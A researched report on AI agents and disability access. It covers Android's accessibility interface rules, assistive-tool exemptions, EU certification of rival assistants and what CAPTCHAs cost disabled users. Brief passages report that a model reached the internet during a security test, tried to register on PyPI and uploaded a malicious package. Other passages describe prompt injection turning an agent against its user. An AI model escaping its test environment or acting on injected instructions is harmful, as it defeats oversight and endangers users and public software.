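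A single task can contain all three kinds of work. The grocery agent reads out the offers, enters the items on the list, and then chooses a substitute for the oat milk. Asking whether a particular action needs a check makes more sense than asking whether agents in general are assistive tools.

People who compare the agent to a screen reader also have to consider who pays for its mistakes. If the agent's actions count as hers, she may also be responsible for the almond milk, and Google already holds users responsible for what its agent buys. Someone could consistently want websites to treat the visit as hers and want the agent's maker to bear part of the cost when the agent ignores her instructions. The comparison gives little guidance on this, because a screen reader does not choose what to buy.

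### Repairing websites or relying on agents

Many accessibility specialists also worry about agents because the owner of a broken website may see no need to repair it if disabled customers can get through it with AI. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, imagines a blind woman using a form with no labels, where her screen reader announces only "button, button, button". She photographs the screen, an AI app explains what each box is for, and she gets through the form. Gullo concludes that the site failed her even though the tool worked.

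The specialists have seen companies take such shortcuts before with overlays, add-ons marketed as a way to make any website accessible with one line of code. Gullo says they do not work, and about a quarter of digital accessibility lawsuits in 2024 concerned websites that used one. A paper from W3C (2025), the consortium that publishes web standards, distinguishes repairs at the source of a page from later adaptations, including those on the user's own device. A website's owner installs an overlay, whereas the user chooses her agent and can switch to another. But owners have to pay for overlays, while customers' agents cost them nothing, which could make agents an even more tempting excuse.

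Eggert's November 2026 post *Band-aid accessibility* raises the same fear about disabled people who use AI coding tools to build accessible apps for themselves. The separate versions fall behind the originals, and users pay for the AI, a cost Eggert calls a "disability tax". A blind shopper with an agent subscription would likewise pay for access that sighted customers get free.

There is not yet good evidence that agents have led companies to neglect their websites. Gullo cites annual scans of a million home pages by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, which found detectable failures on 95.9% of pages in 2024, 94.8% in 2025 and 95.9% in 2026. Gullo suspects that AI-written pages caused the 2026 increase, which is a different problem from owners leaving accessibility to their customers' agents. The measure is also crude, because a page counts as failing whether it has one faint line of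 text or an unusable checkout.

The reply is that disabled people need to shop, work and see a doctor now. Watson writes that the conversation about proper descriptions has gone on for 30 years and that she is losing patience. She reasons that a false description of a jumper leaves her no worse off than no description. This argument is convincing for jumpers but much less so for medicines. Martin Stewart, a 62-year-old who was born blind and uses ChatGPT, Copilot and Innosearch, told Newsworthy in *'A tremendous revolution'* that his capacity was "ever increasing due to AI".

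The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Eggert supports anyone who removes a barrier with AI, and calls this an absolute stance. WebAIM's *A New Path for Digital Accessibility?* welcomes the idea of a personal AI assistant that adapts websites to its user, but argues that developers would still owe everyone equal access even if such an assistant existed. Neither position is a reason to block agents. A block would put pressure on the disabled customer rather than on the company that neglected its website. A company whose own pages are unusable has the weakest case for blocking agents, because its disabled customers would then be unable to use the site either directly or through an agent.

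### Websites built for agents

Some people hope agents will end the dispute by giving companies a commercial reason to make their websites accessible. Lamb, who makes this case most strongly, argues that an agent and a screen reader user both need a text description of what software is and what it can do, so preparing a website for one largely prepares it for the other. Google already directs developers who want agent-friendly websites to the accessibility tree. Lamb thinks agents could bring accessibility "most of the way, paid for by someone else", though he concedes that people, unlike agents, also need a suitable pace and plain language.

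Zong and Elavsky (2026), in *The Web Is Being Made Accessible for AI, Not People*, doubt that the needs of AI agents and disabled people overlap so much. Some websites now publish their content for language models as plain text in a file called llms.txt. A model can take in the whole file at once, but a screen reader user needs headings to jump between and links with clear names. Models can also interpret pictures, which weakens the incentive to write descriptions for blind visitors. Similarly, an agent that spots an unmarked button in a screenshot gives the developer no reason to mark it.

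Any benefit could also disappear. Marcel Qayoom-Taylor, a software engineer, told Newsworthy that developers would drop accessible features if agents found a better way to understand websites, and that 99% of projects wouldn't notice if an update accidentally undid one. When Stewart finds an app that works well with his screen reader, he already wonders whether anybody intended it and hopes the next update won't break it. Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, thinks the effect on accessibility could be good, bad or negligible. The draft charter for a proposed W3C group on agents lists two accessibility groups that it would coordinate with, which gives specialists a chance to influence the standards early.

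WebMCP, a proposed browser standard from Google and Microsoft, would let a shop offer actions such as "add to basket" that agents can call directly instead of clicking through the page. This could make agents more dependable for disabled users. But a shop might offer "place order" to agents while the button on its page remains unusable by keyboard. Lamb warns against this and wants both the agent actions and the page to be complete. The UN committee holds that a disabled person must be free to refuse support or end it at any time, and a blind customer has that freedom only if the shop's page also works without an agent.

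## Exempting recognised assistive tools, and the record of abuse

Comparing an agent to a screen reader does not help a phone or a website work out which programs belong to blind customers, though it may settle how a shop should treat those customers. Assistive agents and banking malware both request permission to read the screen and press buttons in other apps.

The third view is that platforms should keep strict rules for software in general and exempt tools made for disabled people. Its supporters accept that malicious programs and unreliable agents justify the checks, but also that a screen reader or a switch system is useless without freedoms that would be dangerous in most other programs. A platform can examine a small group of assistive tools much more closely than it can examine every app.

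Operating systems are the best test of this idea because their makers have been deciding for almost 20 years which programs may use the accessibility interface. Google has gone furthest by writing an exemption for assistive tools into its app store rules.

### Why the interface has to be powerful

A screen reader has to work in every app on the phone, including those whose developers never thought about blind customers. It must run all the time and detect when a window opens or the user moves to another button. Switch access software must also be able to press any button, so the operating system receives the press from a program rather than a finger.

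Banking malware has used Android's accessibility interface to start transfers from banking apps, record what people typed, put fake login screens over real ones and give itself further permissions, according to The Hacker News' *Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (2026). The malware did not have to break Android's basic protections, because attackers tricked users into switching the permission on. Google's *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026) explains that malicious apps can also use the interface to stop users from uninstalling them.

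If Android hid payment screens from all assistive software, thieves would lose access to them, but blind customers would also be shut out of the screens where mistakes do the most harm. Platforms have therefore concentrated on controlling which programs may use the accessibility interface rather than weakening it.

### Security prompts and the research of 2014 and 2017

Microsoft faced this problem with Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. Vista introduced User Account Control, a prompt that asks for approval before a program changes the system. A malicious program could approve the prompt itself, so Windows shows the prompt on a separate, protected screen by default. Windows also stops ordinary programs from sending clicks and keystrokes to programs with higher privileges.

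That second barrier would also have stopped on-screen keyboards and other assistive software, so Microsoft created an exemption called UIAccess. To use it, a program must declare that it needs the access, carry a trusted digital signature and be installed in a protected folder such as Program Files. The signature shows who published the program, and the folder makes it hard for other software to tamper with it, but neither shows that the program helps disabled people.

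In 2014, Jang and colleagues at Georgia Tech published *A11y Attacks* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility"), a security study of the accessibility features in Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android. They found twelve attacks that got around existing protections, including User Account Control and the barriers that separate apps on iPhones and Android phones. They attributed the weaknesses to trade-offs between compatibility, usability, security and cost, and thought some of these trade-offs were inevitable.

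*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio and colleagues, 2017) examined Android's accessibility permission combined with the permission to draw over other apps. A malicious app with both could control what the user saw and what happened when she responded. None of the 20 people in the user study noticed an attack. Platforms therefore cannot rely on users to notice when a program with access to the accessibility interface misuses it.

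Google has since made the permission harder to grant. The Hacker News reports that the company blocked apps installed from outside the app store from switching the interface on. Android can also stop people from granting the permission during a phone call, when a scammer may be telling them which settings to change. That block could hinder a support worker talking a disabled customer through setting up a real assistive tool.

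### Google's retreat and the accessibility label

Google first tried to reserve the interface for apps with an accessibility purpose in 2017. It backed down after protests from developers who used the interface legitimately for other things, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. By then the interface had become a general way around Android's limits, used by automation tools and apps that changed the look of the phone, and a strict rule would have broken many legitimate apps.

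When Google tried again in 2021, Android offered other ways to build many of those features, as XDA Developers noted. The new rule was also less strict. Other apps could still use the interface, but only tools for disabled people could declare themselves "accessibility tools".

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lists the apps that qualify as accessibility tools. They include screen readers, braille systems, and switch or voice systems for people with limited movement. Tools for people with cognitive or multiple disabilities can also qualify. Since November 2021, developers have had to complete a declaration and get Google's approval. The developer of an accessibility tool states which disabilities it serves, describes a core feature, and sends a short video of the app in use. Other apps must show users a separate notice about the data they collect through the interface and get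 their consent, but accessibility tools are exempt from the notice. The exemption spares disabled users a prompt, but they may get less information about an app with deep access to their phones.

The label later gained a second privilege. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) describes a setting in Android 16 that lets a developer mark part of a screen as sensitive, so that only declared accessibility tools can read it or press anything in it. Google recommends the setting for logins, payments and personal data, and an engineer at the financial company Revolut welcomed it because Revolut had been maintaining its own protection. A blind customer's screen reader still works on a marked payment screen, but a mainstream agent that uses the accessibility interface does not, even if she has given it permission.

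### The ban on apps that plan and act on their own

In October 2025 Google announced a rule aimed at agents, which took effect on 28 January 2026. It bars apps on Google Play from using the accessibility interface to "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions". Fixed scripts, such as opening the map whenever the phone connects to the car, are still allowed because a person decided in advance what would happen. The ban covers AI agents because they choose their own steps.

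Google's *Preview* presents the change as a clarification of existing rules, made because autonomous apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, and act without the user's knowledge or consent. These reasons apply at least as well to an agent that goes wrong as to a program built to steal. Such a program can follow a fixed script, and Google's rules on malware and deception already prohibit it. The new rule probably matters most for honest developers, whose agents could misread a task or follow a prompt injection while controlling every app on the phone.

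Verified accessibility tools are exempt, as long as their autonomous functions serve their core purpose of assisting disabled people. They must still follow Google's other rules, including those on malware and user data.

General assistants cannot get the exemption, because an app's primary purpose must be to help disabled people, and its store description should make that obvious. Google gives the example of a voice-activated assistant for the general public, which does not qualify even though it also helps some people with limited movement. Google lists assistants among the excluded apps, along with antivirus software, password managers and launchers.

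The rule matters for tasks that people can do only in a phone app, and for people who cannot operate the phone. It has no effect on an agent that works in a browser on a remote computer, as ChatGPT's does in the grocery order.

### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Google Play's rule governs what developers may publish. Android 17 adds a technical block on the phone, but only for people who use Advanced Protection, an optional mode that turns on many security features with one switch. Google designed the mode for people at particular risk, such as journalists and officials, and for anyone else who wants more security. Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* dates Android 17's release to 16 June 2026 on Google's Pixel phones, with other manufacturers due to follow from late in the third quarter.

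With the mode on, only verified accessibility tools can use the accessibility interface. Lee confirmed this for the released version in October. In March, Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* had already reported that the system took the accessibility permission away from other apps that had it and refused to grant it again. Testers could not use an app that shows floating notifications until they switched the whole mode off.

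This was an awkward choice for anyone who wanted the mode's other protections, because users could not opt out of most of them individually, according to *Android 17 now lets you customize Advanced Protection and pause it* (Keverenge, 2026). Google made the mode more flexible on 1 December 2026. *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced that users can pause it for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically. Google also moved three features, including the protection against attacks through the USB port, into a group that users choose separately. The limit on the accessibility interface is not one of the three.

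A pause may be enough for someone who needs an agent for one task, such as a weekly order in a supermarket's app. It is much less useful to a man who relies on an agent to operate his phone all day. When the three hours end, he would have to find the setting and pause the mode again without the agent's help.

Employers can now also impose Advanced Protection on the phones they manage. An employee who depends on a general agent could lose access to it if her IT department does this without knowing she uses one.

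### A separate route for agents

Google has built another way for agents to use apps. Android Developers' *The Intelligent OS*, a company post from February 2026, describes two parts. With AppFunctions, an app's developer offers agents particular actions, such as creating a calendar entry. For apps that offer none, Google was developing a system that lets an agent work through the ordinary screens. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an account of its case against Google's parent company, calls this system Computer Control. The agent works in a separate virtual window while the user does something else.

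Google reserves Computer Control for its own services, such as Gemini, so a rival assistant can use neither the accessibility interface nor its replacement. Google has security reasons for each restriction, but together the restrictions also protect Gemini from competition. A disabled person who needs an agent to operate the apps on an Android phone has little choice beyond Gemini and whatever specialist tools exist.

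In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to open Computer Control and ten other features to rivals, free of charge, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Google must comply in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that Google had argued outside apps with such deep access would bypass safeguards that phone manufacturers normally vet. In September Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

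The Commission accepted that some features are too sensitive to open to everyone. For Computer Control and four others, Google may require assistants to pass a privacy and security certification. Google must start taking applications by 1 May 2027 and decide each one within four weeks. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis from Wolters Kluwer, describes some of the conditions. An assistant must have defences against the main risks of AI agents, and its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses. The assistant must also be able to interpret what the user wants and act on it autonomously. Autonomy therefore helps an assistant qualify for Computer Control, even though it disqualifies an ordinary app from using the accessibility interface.

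For disabled people, certification has a large advantage over an exemption for accessibility tools, because it depends on how safe the assistant is rather than who uses it. A paralysed man could use the same assistant as his colleagues without telling anyone about his disability. The Commission also forbids Google from adding cumbersome settings or extra friction for users of rival assistants.

But certification would leave him dependent on a decision by Google, which competes with his assistant. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. The Wolters Kluwer analysis compares this power to Google's existing practice of disabling apps remotely, which has a record of false alarms. Most people could wait for Google to correct a mistaken suspension, but he might be unable to call a taxi or answer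 a message until it did.

### Three apps under Google's rules

The table shows how Google's current rules apply to a screen reader with a built-in agent, a general assistant that a paralysed man depends on, and malware that claims to be an accessibility tool. It covers only what each can do through the accessibility interface.

| App | Planning and acting on its own | With Advanced Protection on | Screen content marked as sensitive |
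|---|---|---|---|
| Screen reader with an agent | Allowed, if this serves its core purpose | Keeps its access | Can read and press it |
| General assistant | Banned | Loses its access | Cannot reach it |
| Malware with a false label | Banned, but possible if Google misses the false label | Keeps its access only if Google misses the false label | Can reach it only if Google misses the false label |

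Suppose a blind woman asks her screen reader to reorder a prescription in a pharmacy app full of unlabelled buttons, and the screen reader's built-in agent finds the right ones. This is close to the ideal case for the exemption, because the screen reader exists for blind people and its ability to act on its own makes it useful on a badly built screen. But Google gives no examples of where an app's "core purpose" ends. If the same agent also sorted her work email, a reviewer would have to decide whether that still counted as assistance with a disability.

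Her agent can also fail in the same ways as any other. The accessibility label offers some protection against dishonest developers, but none against prompt injection, which can make an honest developer's agent act against its user. An attacker would gain more by deceiving this agent than a general assistant, because it can operate payment screens that other apps cannot reach. Its exemption from the ban on autonomous apps is therefore a poor reason to exempt it from confirmation prompts. Google can trust the developer with the interface, and the developer can still have the agent ask her before it pays.

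The general assistant fails the test even though the paralysed man may need it more than the woman needs her screen reader. He talks to it to answer messages, order taxis and turn on the heating, but Google classifies an app by who it is designed for, not by how much a particular user depends on it. He could switch to Gemini if his phone supports Computer Control. He could also use a voice control app, which does qualify, but he would probably have to dictate each step. The assistant's maker could publish a separate version designed for disabled people, though Google's reviewers might not accept a renamed copy.

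Google does trust assistants with other sensitive information. According to Bayton, Android 17 makes most newly built apps wait three hours before they can read text messages containing one-time codes, which limits what malware can do with a stolen password. Assistant apps are exempt, so Android can exempt a program because of what it does for its user, whoever that user is.

Malware that claims to be an accessibility tool should not reach the paralysed man's assistant. Manuel and Clifford write that Google Play will reject an app that falsely uses the label and that Play Protect, Google's malware scanner, will block it on users' phones. If both checks fail, the malware gets the screen reader's privileges.

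### What Microsoft and Apple do

Microsoft lets ordinary desktop programs, whatever their purpose, work in everyday apps through the same Windows interface as screen readers, without a label or special permission. They need UIAccess only to reach programs with higher privileges. The prototype agent that Kodandaram and colleagues tested worked through this interface. A paralysed man can therefore use a general assistant on Windows that Google Play would refuse, but malware on his computer has much the same access.

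Apple takes different approaches on Macs and iPhones. On a Mac, the user decides which programs may control others, whatever their purpose. This suits people who rely on mainstream products, but anyone who can trick the user into changing the setting can get the same access. On the iPhone, Apple supplies the screen reader and switch controls itself and gives outside apps no general way to operate other apps. This blocks the method that banking malware uses on Android, but it also prevents blind users from installing a different screen reader with a built-in agent.

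Apple (2026) defended tight control of agents in its May response to the Commission's draft measures for Android. It argued that the draft relied too heavily on consent screens, because people cannot meaningfully keep track of permanent permissions that several apps hold at once and that affect one another. Apple proposed that assistants pass their requests to a trusted agent within the operating system, which would check each action against what the user had asked for and then carry it out.

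The doubt about consent screens is well founded, because many people have switched on the accessibility permission for malware. Apple also has a commercial interest in the answer, and wrote that applying the same measures to the iPhone would be unlawful. Its complaint that the draft left no room for proper vetting is weaker now that the final decision allows certification.

Unlike an exemption for specialist tools, an agent in the operating system would let a disabled person keep the assistant she prefers. It would also add another place where her request could fail. If the system's agent misunderstood why she wanted something and refused, she would need a way to overrule it without operating the app by hand.

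### Who an exemption leaves out

Many disabled people use the same products as everyone else. Martin Stewart, for example, who was born blind, relies on ChatGPT and Copilot. Mainstream assistants may be free or already on the phone, friends know how to help with them, and using one does not mark a person out as disabled. Some people who would benefit from an accessibility tool, such as an 80-year-old with failing sight or someone with a broken wrist, may never look for one because they do not think of themselves as disabled.

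An exemption for specialist tools could push disabled people towards less secure agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic put a lot of work into resisting prompt injection. A small developer of assistive software can build on one of their models but may not be able to reproduce the monitoring and testing around it. If the law or the platform then directs disabled users to that developer's product, they get access but lose some protection.

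An alternative is to exempt the person instead of the tool, so that a disabled user could give any agent the access she wanted. Someone would then have to establish that she is disabled. Requiring a medical letter would be slow and intrusive, and would exclude people without a diagnosis. It would also leave the company with a list of disabled customers, some with fewer checks on their accounts, which would be useful to a fraudster. Self-declaration would avoid the paperwork, but a scammer who can persuade someone to switch on the accessibility permission can also persuade her to declare that she is disabled.

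Google's exemption avoids this problem because its reviewers examine the app and don't need to know anything about the user. This answers the objection that an exemption must require proof of disability. However, the exemption misses people who have a real need but use ordinary tools. Certifying agents for everyone would cover both groups without a medical letter, so it is the better solution for general assistants if Google applies it fairly. Specialist tools would still need their own exemption, because the European conditions, as Wolters Kluwer describes them, include advanced reasoning, which a simple switch system lacks.

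### Forged labels

The more privileges a platform attaches to a label, the more a criminal gains by forging it. In 2021 Google's label did little more than exempt an app from the notice about data collection. It now carries more privileges, so the incentive to forge it has grown.

An app gets the label by declaring it in its own files, so the protection depends on how well Google checks the claim. The video that developers submit shows the app only as it was when they recorded it. Developers must send a new declaration if they change how the app uses the interface, and Google may suspend apps or close accounts over deceptive or undeclared uses. But a criminal who planned to change the app after approval would not send a new declaration, and might be willing to lose the account.

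Google's announcements include no figures for how many false tools pass the review or how many genuine ones fail it. A false tool that passes can be used to rob anyone who installs it, and rejecting a genuine one leaves disabled people without it. If Google made its reviews slower and stricter in response to a wave of forgeries, a volunteer who maintains a free switch-access app would have more trouble getting through them than a large company would.

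Even if some labels are forged, the exemption can still leave people safer than a rule that lets any app ask for the interface. Without a label requirement, an attacker only needs to trick the user into granting the permission. Under Advanced Protection, the attacker must also get a false tool past Google, and Google can withdraw the label from every phone once it discovers the fraud. The exemption would be safer still if Google granted the privileges separately, so that a tool that only reads the screen aloud could not also make payments.

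An exemption is much harder to apply on the web. Google can inspect an app before it reaches a phone, but a supermarket cannot inspect the programs that visit its website, and attackers could describe theirs as assistive. CAPTCHA accommodations attract the same kind of abuse. Signed agents would be harder to imitate, because their web requests carry a cryptographic signature showing which service runs them. But the signature of a mainstream service such as ChatGPT would show only that ChatGPT had sent the request, not whether the customer was blind. To let blind customers use ChatGPT, the supermarket would have to let all its customers use it.

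## What CAPTCHAs and identity checks cost disabled users, and what they still stop

A supermarket can test visitors to its website with a CAPTCHA or an identity check, but it cannot inspect the programs that visit. AI agents usually leave these tests to the user, even when a test requires sight or dexterity she lacks.

Advances in AI have weakened CAPTCHAs much more than most identity checks, because a program that can read distorted letters still doesn't have the user's password.

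### How each test works and whom it excludes

The original CAPTCHA, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, shows distorted letters and asks the visitor to type them. Screen readers cannot read letters in a picture, so website owners normally attach a text description, but describing these letters would give every program the answer. W3C's draft note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021) says the distortion also prevents many people with low vision or dyslexia from reading the letters. As programs got better at reading, designers distorted the letters further, until people with good sight struggled too.

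In an image grid, the visitor must select every square that contains, for example, a traffic light. These grids exclude blind people entirely, and someone using a magnifier may see only two or three squares at a time. Hecks, in *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA*, describes grids that keep loading new pictures until none of them fits, which is hard for people with limited movement. If scanning takes one second per square, a switch user may wait nine seconds to reach the last square in a grid of nine, and must scan again for each new picture.

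A slider test asks the visitor to drag a puzzle piece into a gap. A hand tremor can make this impossible, and some switch and eye-gaze systems make dragging very awkward. W3C says these tests should work with several kinds of input, but warns that controls a screen reader can operate may also let a program complete the puzzle. Other websites use arithmetic or word puzzles. These require less hand control but shut out some people with dyscalculia (difficulty with numbers) and other cognitive disabilities.

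Audio CAPTCHAs are the usual alternative for blind people. The user listens to a recording of letters, digits or words spoken over background noise and types them. A sound can't be studied at length like a picture on a screen, and few audio tests have reliable controls for replaying part of the recording. The screen reader also speaks each letter as the user types it, often over the next letter in the recording. In Marketplace's *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013), one user described listening to a test about 30 times without passing.

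Since 2018, Google has also offered reCAPTCHA v3, which gives visitors nothing to solve. It scores how likely each visitor is to be human, and the website's operator decides what to do when the score is unclear. The earlier v2, which many websites still use, starts with a box marked "I'm not a robot" and collects information about mouse movements, keyboard use, cookies and browser plug-ins.

W3C welcomes tests that require no action from the visitor, except for the personal data they collect. But it reports that reCAPTCHA v2 often shows a picture test in response to keyboard navigation, which many disabled people rely on. W3C's own trials on Google's test page mostly went smoothly, though private browsing or blocked cookies could trigger the picture test. *Top 12 Barriers*, a 2025 conference handout, suggests that CAPTCHAs may be even worse for people who use a keyboard without a screen reader.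 These accounts indicate that invisible scoring can misjudge disabled people, but none gives an error rate. An assistive agent may score badly simply because it is a program.

### What studies with blind people measured

The best-known figures are 17 years old. Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, collected ten types of audio CAPTCHA from major websites, including Google, Facebook and PayPal, and tested them on 89 blind and 73 sighted people. Blind participants passed 43% of the audio tests on the first try, and sighted participants passed 39%. Sighted participants also had an easier option that blind people lacked, picture tests, and passed nearly 80% of them in about ten seconds.

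Blind participants took more than twice as long as sighted people on the same audio CAPTCHAs. They had to use a screen reader to move between the play button and the answer box, and missed part of the recording while doing so. Bigham and Cavender built a version that let people pause and rewind with keys inside the answer box. First-try success on the same recordings rose from 42.9% to 68.5%. The new controls didn't make the test easier for attackers, so the difficulty of using the old ones had never protected the websites.

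Later researchers changed the recordings. Jain, Tripathi and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Usable and Secure Audio reCAPTCHA*, tested designs with 19 visually impaired people in person and 60 sighted people online. In the most successful design, listeners hear a short phrase and say the last two words aloud. The rest of the phrase gives context, and speaking the answer avoids the clash with the screen reader.

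Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Blind and Human*, recruited 67 visually impaired people, mostly from the United States and India, who made 2,247 attempts at audio CAPTCHAs over up to three weekly sessions. In one design, participants kept a running total of small numbers. In the others, they counted a repeated character, copied letters with longer pauses between them, or counted the sounds in a category, such as birdsong. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested 63 people on seven audio designs, including sums and character counting.

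| Study | Test | Participants | Passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigham and Cavender | Ten types from live websites | 89 blind people | 43% | 50.9 seconds |
| Jain and colleagues | Random digits | 19 visually impaired people | 26.7% | Not given here |
| Jain and colleagues | Last two words of a phrase | 19 visually impaired people | 81.3% | 14.5 seconds |
| Fanelle and colleagues | Standard letters and digits | 67 visually impaired people | 42.9% | 53.6 seconds |
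| Fanelle and colleagues | Running total | 67 visually impaired people | 89.2% | 31.7 seconds |
| Ding and colleagues | Seven designs | 63 people | 61.9% | Not given here |

The studies differ too much for the table to show a trend. Bigham and Cavender used tests from live websites, while the standard test in *Blind and Human* was the researchers' own imitation. The 63 people in the 2026 study included sighted participants, so its higher pass rate does not mean that audio tests have become easier for blind people. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. Jain and colleagues found that the same visually impaired people passed barely a quarter of random-digit tests but four-fifths of tests that let them repeat two words from a phrase.

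Easier tests were often less secure. Fanelle and colleagues found that ordinary speech recognition could transcribe six of the nine recordings with longer pauses, and that random guesses would pass the counting tests about 9% of the time. They recommended their designs only for low-risk uses such as comment forms.

Surveys reach many more people than studies that measure success rates, but they measure annoyance instead. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, from December 2023 and January 2024, 1,539 people ranked the things that gave them the most trouble online. CAPTCHAs came first by a clear margin, ahead of menus that don't work as expected and buttons with meaningless names. Disabled respondents were twice as likely as others to name CAPTCHAs. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results*, from July and August 2026, contains no new ranking, so the older one is still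 the latest, but it shows that 40.6% of the 1,780 respondents commonly use AI for guidance with online tasks. Both surveys relied on volunteers, who may not be typical of screen reader users.

### Three attempts at a 50% chance

Suppose a website allows three attempts at a CAPTCHA and a blind customer has a 50% chance of passing each one. Her chance of failing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, so the website locks out one such customer in eight. If she has to pass before every weekly shop, she can expect to lose her order six or seven times a year. Even when she passes, she may spend a minute or two on a step that takes a sighted customer ten seconds.

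The same calculation gives a lockout rate of nearly one in five at the 43% success rate that Bigham and Cavender measured, and about one in 18 at the 61.9% in the 2026 study.

All these results rest on the optimistic assumption that each attempt is independent of the last. Bigham and Cavender found that second and third attempts rarely helped, probably because someone who cannot make out one recording will struggle with the next. In the extreme case, half of customers always pass and half never do, so the average pass rate is still 50% but the website locks out one customer in two. The real share locked out by a test like this is probably between one in eight and one in two.

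### People the studies mostly leave out

A deafblind person who reads with a braille display cannot use a picture or audio CAPTCHA. WCAG allows CAPTCHAs that come in forms for different senses, so a website can offer both picture and audio versions and still exclude this person. *Google Acquires reCAPTCHA* (2009), a post by a disability lawyer, raised this problem and pointed out that many older people have both hearing and sight loss.

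Website owners might underestimate how many people are both blind and deaf or hard of hearing. In the 2026 WebAIM survey, 115 respondents (6.5%) were. Yet none of the 67 people in *Blind and Human* used a braille display. Some had hearing problems and had trouble with voices that the researchers had slowed down and deepened. Deafblind people could read a question in plain text, but language models can read it too.

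There is also little data on people with limited movement or cognitive disabilities. Only 33 respondents to the 2026 WebAIM survey reported a motor disability and 53 a cognitive or learning disability, and people who don't use a screen reader had little reason to answer. W3C cites research by Gafni and Nagar showing that people with learning disabilities solve distorted-text tests less reliably, and says that puzzle tests are still largely unstudied with this group. Researchers still tend to test new designs with blind people first. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) compares Google's reCAPTCHA with a test based on thermal images, and 20 of its 50 volunteers were visually impaired.

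For people who control their computers with a switch, the case against image grids and sliders is based mainly on how the tests work rather than on measured pass rates. It is still a good case, because anyone can count the steps a switch user needs to complete a test and compare them with the time the website allows.

### What CAPTCHAs still stop in 2026

AI can now solve many CAPTCHAs. Hecks cites a 2024 study in which programs passed Google's image grids up to 100% of the time, depending on the object in the pictures, and reports that programs can read distorted text with over 97% accuracy. In the 2026 audio study by Ding and colleagues, two kinds of AI system passed about 42% and 50% of the tests. Those systems were well behind the best available in December 2026, so current pass rates are probably higher.

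People in the same study passed 61.9% of the tests, only 12 percentage points more than the better AI system. A test with such a small gap cannot reliably distinguish people from programs. Failing also harms people more, because a program can try again thousands of times, while a customer who fails three times loses her order.

Ding and colleagues propose an audio CAPTCHA based on an illusion in human hearing. All 63 participants, some of them visually impaired, passed on the first attempt, and none of the AI systems passed. This is the best result so far for both access and security, but the researchers did not test the CAPTCHA against systems trained specifically to beat it, and earlier audio CAPTCHAs also worked until attackers had a reason to adapt. It also still excludes deaf and deafblind people.

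There is evidence that CAPTCHAs can still delay a capable AI. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported in September that one had stumped Anthropic's Mythos 5, among the strongest models of the time. The model had reached the internet during a security test and was trying to open an account with PyPI, the Python software index. Anthropic's account of its security incidents also records that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, so the CAPTCHA seems to have delayed the model but provided little protection.

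These results are compatible because laboratory studies usually measure whether a program can solve the puzzle, whereas a live website may also consider the visitor's browser, network and behaviour. A program can therefore get the answer right and still fail the check. These hidden signals help security, but they can also count against a person who browses with a keyboard and a screen reader.

CAPTCHAs also raise an attacker's costs, even when the attacker can solve every one. If each pass costs a tenth of a cent, an attacker who tries a million stolen passwords to open a thousand accounts pays $1,000, or a dollar an account. That price would deter someone who expects to make a few dollars from a million spam comments, but hardly someone who expects to make $100 on each concert ticket. CAPTCHAs therefore protect best against bulk abuse that earns little per attempt.

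An assistive agent that follows the rules may be easier to stop than a criminal's program. ChatGPT's cloud browser hands a CAPTCHA to its user, even if the model could solve it. Criminals have no reason to follow such a rule. As AI gets better at these tests, more of the burden falls on disabled people whose agents are designed to respect them.

A supermarket should know what each of its CAPTCHAs is for, even if it can't safely remove them all right away. W3C advises website owners to assess the risk to each service, demand no more of visitors than the risk requires, and keep checking whether the test works. By that standard, a CAPTCHA is much easier to justify on a login page where attackers are trying large numbers of stolen passwords than on a page of opening hours.

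### Accommodations and the programs that abuse them

Companies that supply CAPTCHAs know that some people cannot solve them. hCaptcha, whose usual test is an image grid, offers two alternatives. One is a text-only challenge that users can read with a screen reader or braille display, but it appears only if the website's owner has switched it on.

The other is an accessibility authorisation, which hCaptcha offers on every website it protects. The user signs up with an email address, without having to prove a disability, and receives a cookie, a small file that her browser stores. When she next meets an hCaptcha test, the cookie either lets her through or brings up an accessible challenge. This could be much better than an audio test for a deafblind person or someone with a severe tremor, because they may not have to solve anything.

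However, it is more work than clicking on traffic lights. She has to learn that the scheme exists, sign up before she can finish what she was doing, and log in periodically to renew the cookie. She can use it only several times a day, and must open the emailed link on each of her devices. Many browsers and privacy tools block such cookies, so hCaptcha gives instructions for changing the settings in each browser. A disabled user may therefore have to give up some protection from tracking to get in.

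Hecks describes users who got endless error messages while signing up and ended up back at the standard test. If the website had not enabled the text version, that test was an image grid that does not work with a screen reader. These complaints don't establish how often this happens, but they show that an accommodation can satisfy a checklist and still leave someone locked out.

The cookie is tied to one browser, but an assistive agent such as ChatGPT's uses a different one on a remote computer. The shopper would probably have to open her emailed link in that remote browser, using the same takeover screen that may not work with her screen reader.

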